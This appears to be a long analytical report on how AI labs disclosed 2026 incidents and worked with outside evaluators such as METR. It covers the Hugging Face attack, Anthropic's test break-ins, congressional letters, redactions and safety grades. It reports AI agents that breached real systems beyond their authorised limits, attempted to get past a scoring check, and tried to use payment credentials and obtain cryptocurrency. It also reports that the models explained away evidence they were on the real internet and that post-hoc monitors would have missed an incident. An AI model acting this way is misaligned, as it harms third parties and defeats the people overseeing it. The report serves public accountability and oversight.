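The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. The incidents involved only six test runs, or about one in 23,500, and Anthropic later said it had generally run automated reviews on just a sample of test transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). A random 5% sample, for example, would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.95⁶). Without OpenAI's notice, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the incidents.

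In the July post, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic commended OpenAI for its disclosure, then listed ways its own case differed. For example, its models had not needed to break out of anything, and the newest one had stopped when it realised its target was real.

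A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and misaligned behaviour. In early September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now thought that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the original transcript, it usually continued the attack, so Anthropic acknowledged that the model's original decision to stop may have been lucky.

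Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other kinds of tests, and found no further case of similar severity. The 31 August post had not mentioned the missed transcripts. Anthropic may have needed time to examine them and contact the victims, but for a while the public had a count that the company knew might be too low.

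The table shows the main points on which the two companies changed or extended their accounts.

| Lab | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test | Most already had an answer and were trying to get past a scoring check that they wrongly expected |
| OpenAI | Security staff discovered the activity internally | Staff had seen related activity in late May and had two more warnings before the attack |
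| Anthropic | Three incidents, the earliest in April | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
| Anthropic | Mainly an operational failure | Also a failure of alignment, with reckless behaviour and biased reasoning |

Neither company seems to have lied in its first account, and both had warned that their findings might change. But a first account reaches the most readers, and the early mistakes and omissions all made the companies look better. Anthropic had less excuse for its confident explanation, because it could have reported what the models did without claiming to know what they believed.

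### Representative Casar's letters

On 10 August, Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, wrote to both companies. Twenty-nine signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026).

In a letter dated 10 August 2026, Casar and other lawmakers asked Anthropic to answer 17 questions and publish the logs by 24 August. They asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic of the danger, whether it had found every incident, and how often in the past year models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits. They also challenged its claim that the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. The published evidence seemed to come only from the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning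 often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. It described some follow-up experiments and said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. In Casar's second letter to Anthropic, dated 2 September 2026, he called this "insufficient". By his account, Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of the questions and had withheld:

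- the logs
- the number of times its internal models had exceeded their limits in the past year, and whether it had told anyone
- which internal systems a compromised model could reach
- which models, kinds of tests and time period its search had covered
- how one model had tried to obtain money, and how close it had come
- its rules for reporting such incidents to its leaders, the victims and the government.

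Casar argued that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim about safeguards without seeing the logs. Citing OpenAI's admission that its staff had seen warning signs in May, he again asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed anything unusual before 23 July.

Anthropic filled several of these gaps in its September post. It published the transcript of one incident, explained that the model had tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency, and gave the results of its experiments. It also conceded the point about relying on a model's stated beliefs. It still did not say how often its internal models had exceeded their limits in the past year.

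OpenAI answered on 31 August, mostly by referring the lawmakers to its conference talk, blog post and other published reports. By then it had made much more public than Anthropic had, including an outside investigation. Casar still complained in a letter to OpenAI on 2 September 2026 that it had withheld the logs and not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. In a footnote, OpenAI had mentioned earlier activity in May and June without counting or describing it. It had also neither confirmed nor denied a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

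Some of Casar's demands were unrealistic. No lab could honestly guarantee that such an incident would never happen again, and Anthropic had said it was withholding most transcripts to protect the victims. But protecting the victims was no reason to withhold a count of how often its models had exceeded their limits, which would have shown the public whether these incidents were unusual. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

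### Credit and criticism

OpenAI's first notice struck some readers as advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called it "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI also used the notice to invite security teams to apply for access to its models and to argue that defenders needed such tools, which gives this view some support.

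OpenAI's August documents were much more self-critical. METR thanked the company for access to staff and about 1,300 transcripts, and said this set "an excellent precedent". Casar and some online commenters objected that OpenAI had limited which dates and questions the investigators could examine. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that OpenAI had admitted the problem, investigated it and announced changes, but called this "the least that the company can do". The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

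In an online discussion, one AI writer called it fortunate that the agents had attacked another company, because otherwise the public would not have learned about the failures inside OpenAI. This is plausible, since some staff had known about unauthorised internet access since May and OpenAI disclosed nothing about it until there was an outside victim. OpenAI may have been disorganised rather than secretive, because the people who saw the early signs had not made their importance clear to those in charge of security. Either explanation gives critics who want prompt disclosure reason to worry.

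Critics of Anthropic focused on its explanation. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Mowshowitz argued that the important failure was one of alignment, because Claude should have realised it was operating in the real world and alerted Anthropic. The company's later findings largely supported his view. When Anthropic admitted on 31 August to a "failure of operational security", TechSpot called the wording "classic corpo-speak". By then, though, Anthropic was also describing the models' behaviour as misaligned, as Mowshowitz had wanted.

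### Changes the labs promised

Both companies promised stronger isolation for tests and closer monitoring. Much of OpenAI's monitoring covers a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The table lists the main promises and the evidence for each.

| Lab | Promise | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withdraw the research model that led the attack | OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of it by 25 July and locked up the weights |
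| OpenAI | Monitor the chain of thought of its most capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests | OpenAI says it now requires this, and that some work can't resume until it has made further upgrades |
| OpenAI | Pause an activity if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | OpenAI says staff are expected to do this; automatic shutdown is still in development |
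| OpenAI | Delay its largest planned training run | OpenAI said on 26 August that the run was still on hold |
| Anthropic | Block escape attempts in real time | Anthropic says it has installed the monitor and found it reliable in its own tests |
| Anthropic | Require outside testers to isolate models, check the isolation and state which targets are allowed | Anthropic says outside tests have resumed under these rules |
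| Anthropic | Publish one incident's transcript within a week of 30 July | It released the transcript in September |
| Anthropic | Regularly publish findings about model behaviour beyond its system cards | It said in September that it was setting up the process |

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it tuned the monitoring knowing what had happened. The "Changes made" section of its technical report includes tools that OpenAI was still developing. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model, though it released the model on 3 September, eight days after the report.

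Anthropic reported some evidence against its own fixes. One set of its new monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because they also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. In a recreation of that incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. By reporting that the transcript monitors would have failed, Anthropic gave outsiders more reason to believe its claim that its real-time monitor works.

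Some coverage gave Anthropic too much credit. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* listed a transfer of 150 product engineers to security among the new measures. In its post, Anthropic described the transfer as part of an effort that began in April, and said that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. It admitted that the effort had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

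### Whether coming forward helped

OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might soon have identified the company without its help. Anthropic's victims had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic's disclosure was better evidence of candour, as was OpenAI's later admission about May.

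Suppose, for example, that 80% of candid labs and 30% of other labs would report a break-in that nobody outside had noticed. An observer who thought a lab was 50% likely to be candid should raise that estimate to 73% after such a report. If 98% of candid labs and 90% of others would admit a break-in once a victim had evidence against them, an admission should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to only 52%.

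Anthropic's disclosure, too, was partly self-interested. OpenAI's notice had made people likely to ask other labs about their tests, and an employee might have leaked the answer. Both companies had also announced in June that they had filed confidentially to go public, as CFO Dive noted, and investors could have sued if either had hidden a serious failure.

Both companies faced political scrutiny even though they had come forward. Casar told each company, in the same words, that its "unwillingness" to provide information was "deeply concerning". Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its technical report, and by then other states had asked it to preserve documents. This does not show that going first made OpenAI's treatment worse, because its attack was also larger than Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI might also have faced a harsher response if Hugging Face had exposed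 the attack instead.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the OpenAI incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack. The bill's reporting duty would not have covered an incident during structured testing.

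OpenAI's disclosure may have helped others more than it helped OpenAI. It led Anthropic to find break-ins that the victims had missed, and it helped Casar ask better questions. Anthropic also used the attack details OpenAI published to build simulations for testing its own models, and thanked OpenAI for publishing them.

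## Outside evaluators inside the labs

After the Hugging Face attack, investigators for METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices and could read some of the company's records themselves. Someone who distrusts a lab may still believe an outside evaluator, as long as the evaluator would have revealed any serious problem.

### Why the terms matter

Suppose that a lab has a serious problem. A reader will learn about it from an evaluator only if the evaluator gets the relevant records, recognises the problem in them and manages to publish it. Let *a* be the probability of the first step, and let *d* and *p* be the probabilities of the second and third, given that the earlier steps have happened. Then:

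chance that the reader hears of the problem = *a* × *d* × *p*

If the values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the chance is 28%. A reader who initially thought the lab was 50% likely to have a serious problem should lower that estimate only to 42% after a reassuring report, assuming the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the values are 0.9, 0.8 and 1, the chance is 72%, and the reader's estimate should fall to 22%.

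The terms of the engagement largely determine these numbers. Access and scope limit *a*, because an evaluator who is allowed to see only one week of logs can't find what happened the week before. A short visit lowers *d*. Payment can lower both *d* and *p*, because an evaluator who needs the lab's money has a reason to look less closely or write less bluntly. The lab lowers *p* directly if it can veto or redact the report.

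Some evaluators also have the right to say that the lab redacted something. This lets readers know that the report is incomplete, though they still can't see the missing finding.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, faced a controversy over payment, access and secrecy. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems. It kept most of them secret because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being able to solve the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

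In January 2025, a pseudonymous LessWrong user complained that Epoch had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, wrote that six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have access that other labs would not. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

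Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, apologised on LessWrong. He said that Epoch's contract had forbidden it to disclose the partnership until around the time o3 was announced, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors that a lab was funding the project, but it had not done so systematically and had not named OpenAI. He promised that in future collaborations Epoch would try to tell contributors from the start who was paying, who could see their work and what it was for.

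The apology explained the secrecy but could not show that o3's score was sound. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model independently. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on those than on the others, outsiders would have reason to suspect it had learned the answers.

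In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated in December, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had since changed. But outsiders now had a score that did not come from the company selling the model. Epoch also disclosed which problems OpenAI owned and could see. The contributors should have been told this before they wrote the problems.

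### METR's engagements

METR avoids Epoch's first difficulty by taking no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading labs or at their direction. It still depends on labs for access, and for a long time they offered little. In an online discussion about Anthropic's safety policy, an Anthropic employee called strong third-party auditing a "fabricated option" because no organisation seemed able to do it. A critic replied that METR was willing to try, but that in its early work with labs, they had given it neither enough access for a proper evaluation nor permission to publish.

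The table compares six of METR's later engagements.

| Engagement | What METR could examine | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with other material | METR warned that its methods could not withstand a developer trying to game the review |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other non-public evidence | METR reviewed two versions of the report and published both reviews |
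| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their chains of thought and non-public evidence | Companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Staff and about 1,300 transcripts over six days | OpenAI limited the dates and questions |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither |
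| Research acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal test scores, training data and interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so |

The sabotage reports assessed the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer or users. In the first, Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the redactions withheld from the public. METR thought the process was much closer than earlier ones to the scrutiny it hoped for.

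A lab can also revise its report in response to a review, which makes it hard for readers to tell what the evaluator was criticising. For the March review, METR (2026) published its assessments of both the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report and explained how the assessments differed. It did the same in May for its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and recommended that people read its original review.

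In that May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR relied partly on its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also caught Anthropic counting a missing survey response as a "no". These findings are embarrassing for Anthropic, but they make METR's agreement more convincing, because METR evidently did not just accept the lab's argument.

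METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm, and what would stop them. METR wrote a private report for each company and surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI. In the public report, METR said that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful even when a lab has removed nothing, because readers would otherwise have to guess whether it had.

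The October 2026 review of the misalignment section had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic suggested minor changes but did not make the reviewers change any conclusions. A lab's veto weakens a review even when unused, because readers see only the reviews the lab allowed. The reviewers expected later engagements to have different terms.

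METR has also tested whether labs could catch their own models misbehaving. According to METR's *Updates*, an employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published similar findings from three weeks at OpenAI, where its employee worked with one from Redwood Research. *Updates* also lists two security incidents at METR itself. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but a lab can reasonably worry about what an evaluator might leak.

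### What Anthropic said about its research speed in August

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. In it, the company said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for its products and internal systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and later articles reported that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the speed of progress as an early warning that AI may be starting to improve itself quickly.

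Anthropic's report included some unflattering admissions, among them that for eleven months the company had not applied its filters against biological weapons to contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that he had at first been sceptical of these periodic reports and had been wrong. He was impressed that Anthropic had volunteered so much new information, including some he found "rather alarming". His opinion of the company improved moderately, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

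METR could check that condition because Anthropic had given it a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the private and public versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version learned only that the speed-up had not reached two.

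METR then used figures from the private report to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The result supports Anthropic's literal statement, but nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, for example, and was equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but not enough to justify stating flatly that the speed-up was below two.

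In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

In August, Anthropic rounded an uncertain estimate in the direction that avoided a warning and left out its own doubts, but it does not seem to have lied. This omission was smaller than the ones OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack, though it concerned a figure that outsiders could not estimate for themselves. In Anthropic's favour, it gave METR the less certain version and let METR publish the comparison, although it had the right to redact any non-public information in the review. This suggests that Anthropic was not determined to hide the difference.

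### The eleven weeks and the missing evidence

In its larger assessment, also published on 5 November, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens (units of model usage) from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

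Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The twofold estimate is of how fast the models improve, whatever the cause, whereas the measure in Anthropic's August report is of how much AI speeds up the staff.

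The main published evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 points a year and were now gaining 29, according to a Korean-language summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), an acceleration of about 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Someone reading only the public evidence could reasonably conclude that progress had barely accelerated.

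In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

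Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, now the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

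The reason for the redactions is serious, because evidence about how a lab speeds up its research may well show a competitor how to do the same. People who worry about a race between labs should not want Anthropic to publish it. But the same argument would justify hiding nearly all the evidence on this question, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

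Cotra, a METR researcher, has argued that publishing more evidence about risk lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for labs to get away with choosing friendly ones. In September, she wrote that someone who read METR's Hugging Face report carefully could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers of the acceleration assessment could not do this, because they got METR's verdict and only the weaker part of the case for it.

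Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, although METR said that its access exceeded expectations. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and didn't get the chance to. According to the Korean summary, the contract had included a check on how Anthropic divided its computing power, but Anthropic removed that check partway through the work. If so, that is more concerning than a limit both sides had accepted at the start.

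A critic could welcome the access and still want fewer redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who had welcomed the August report, gave "kudos to Anthropic for allowing this investigation". He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. Although he trusted the company enough to believe that the evidence was sensitive, he supported Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

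Cotra read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed a more serious threshold in its policy, for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

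### Pledges of employee-like access

By then Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outsiders much closer access. In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company host a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

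Less than a week later, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions that the labs should meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). OpenAI then published its own conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these covered four areas of work and seven principles, and that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers often accept such a delay because publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. The delay makes less sense when assessors find that a company has misled people, because the company then has only its own account to correct.

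Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators and says the company was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to them, so evaluators would see the material and share their evidence and conclusions.

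Neither Amodei nor Altman had defined "employee-like". Most of Anthropic's employees, for example, can use some models that the public can't, but METR did not have this access during its eleven weeks. This did not break Amodei's pledge, because METR had not asked for the access and the project began a month before he made the pledge. But critics will find it difficult to say when a lab has broken such a vague promise.

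### The firing of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 9 October, less than a month after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

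Korbak reported being told that the problem was his manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. The three gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and explained the circumstances of each case:

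- Korbak said that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its rules as the work went on. He had tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni had been discussing an agreement with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, had kept his managers informed, and had understood that senior people supported the work.
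- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. She said that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Only one of the three firings, Korbak's, clearly concerned METR. A company can want outside scrutiny and still object to an employee who shares more than it has approved. But the researchers have given a specific account, while OpenAI's public explanation was vague. OpenAI could have said which rules they broke without revealing the information itself.

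The firings may weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right about all three. Evaluators learn much from talking to staff, who may now say less because they don't know what they are allowed to share. Korbak and colleagues feared that this was already happening, and asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also worried that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR or restricting evaluators' access. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the episode exposed the dangers of leaving oversight to the companies.

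OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme has rules for discussions with employees, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors work on site in a secure environment.

The restrictions disappointed many safety researchers, who said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and their planned investigations, and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but said that they did not have employee-level access. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House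 Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had agreed to work with independent evaluators, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI was retreating from that pledge but hoped the pilot would lead to its fulfilment.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and could lose any authority it had if Anthropic chose to take it away. In Gyges's view, naming METR as a check comparable to a bank supervisor was so unconvincing that it looked like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

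Some of the evidence for the first objection came from METR itself, which had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted lab employees. Gyges appreciated this candour but thought METR had understated the problem. Accountants are not allowed to audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the same rules.

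METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. Its funding rules deal with money better than with friendships, and they don't cover the free model usage it gets from labs. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate, but METR could do little of this work if labs stopped giving it access.

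METR's record is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It found fault with Anthropic's evidence in May and with its wording in November, shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an article on METR's work, led with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which investors might welcome. METR also agreed in both reviews that the immediate risk of catastrophe was low. It may well have been right, but it has not yet had to tell the public that a lab's models are too dangerous to keep using, which would be the hardest test of its independence.

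The objection about staffing is now somewhat weaker. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August 2026. In an earlier online discussion, someone from METR argued that labs' willingness to share access and information limited its work more than capacity or expertise. Still, the equivalent of two and a half people is a small team for judging how fast a company of Anthropic's size is advancing, and OpenAI's programme gives METR another lab to cover.

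METR largely accepts the third objection, that a lab can shut it out. The same person said that METR had tried to dispel the idea that it had official oversight of all the labs and would tell everyone if something really concerning was happening. METR has since disclosed when Anthropic could veto or redact a review, and when its own conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see. METR has less power than a bank supervisor. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for being too critical, but Anthropic could decline to renew METR's access, and METR could not compel it to. METR also can't make a lab stop using a dangerous model, so it lacks the power that most reassured people in Slovic's study of nuclear plants.

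A lab's freedom to refuse outside evaluators helps people judge its motives. A company that keeps admitting an evaluator after a critical report shows that it is willing to accept some embarrassment. Anthropic did this between METR's May review and its eleven-week assessment. But this signal is useful only if the public would find out when access ended or shrank, so evaluators need the right to announce those changes as well as redactions.

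## What gradings, surveys, resignations and hiring show about trust

Critics such as Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz have said publicly when a lab's conduct made them trust it less, or occasionally more. Their statements show that some people changed their minds, but not how many, or whether quieter people agreed. A good measure of trust would cover a known group of people, distinguish between labs and give figures for several dates. Each available measure does only part of this. The measures provide some evidence that experts had lost faith in the labs' promises by mid-2026, and almost none that trust later recovered.

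### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded leading AI companies since late 2024. A panel of experts from universities and non-profits reviews evidence about each company and grades the company from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for information sharing, the area closest to disclosure.

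| Lab | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Information sharing in the same three editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | A-, A-, B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | B, B, B- |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | B, C, B- |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D, D-, D+ |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | C+, C, D |

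OpenAI's fall to a C in July 2026 means very little. It lost 0.03 points, which took it just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage in that edition still lists it as a C+. If five reviewers marked each area, three of them could have caused the whole fall by each lowering one mark by a single step, or about 0.3 points. xAI lost 0.52 points, which is much harder to explain by such small changes.

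The Future of Life Institute kept the same scale across the three editions but changed its panel, indicators and list of companies.

| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Indicators | Companies that answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 6 | 33 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 9 | 7 | 37 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

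In December 2025 the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, added three indicators for voluntary commitments, and moved lobbying from governance to information sharing. In July 2026 it added indicators for safety incidents and military use. These changes make it risky to attribute a change in a company's mark to a particular dispute. For example, Google DeepMind's mark for information sharing fell from B to C in December 2025, but its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro may not be the reason. The company had received the B in the July 2025 edition, for which the institute collected evidence while the report was late, and by December the reviewers were also marking its lobbying.

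Some indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, for example by answering the survey or endorsing its October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so reviewers take on trust much of what critics question in a disclosure controversy.

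Between the last two editions, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, yet its overall score fell by only 0.01 and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers considered its framework the most detailed of any company's, which is compatible with having less faith that Anthropic would keep its promises. The institute advised the company to "restore credibility of commitments".

The written findings are better evidence about trust than the grades. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic, as companies whose leaders' reassuring messages did not match their commercial conduct or their position on legislation. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, welcomed chief executives' talk of coordinating a slowdown but said in a comment the institute published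 that they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

The panel is also small, and lab employees have no seat on it. Four people marked all three editions, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose lawyer has criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether grades changed because reviewers changed their minds or because the panel's membership changed. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the July 2026 edition on 3 June, too early to cover Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers.

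### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

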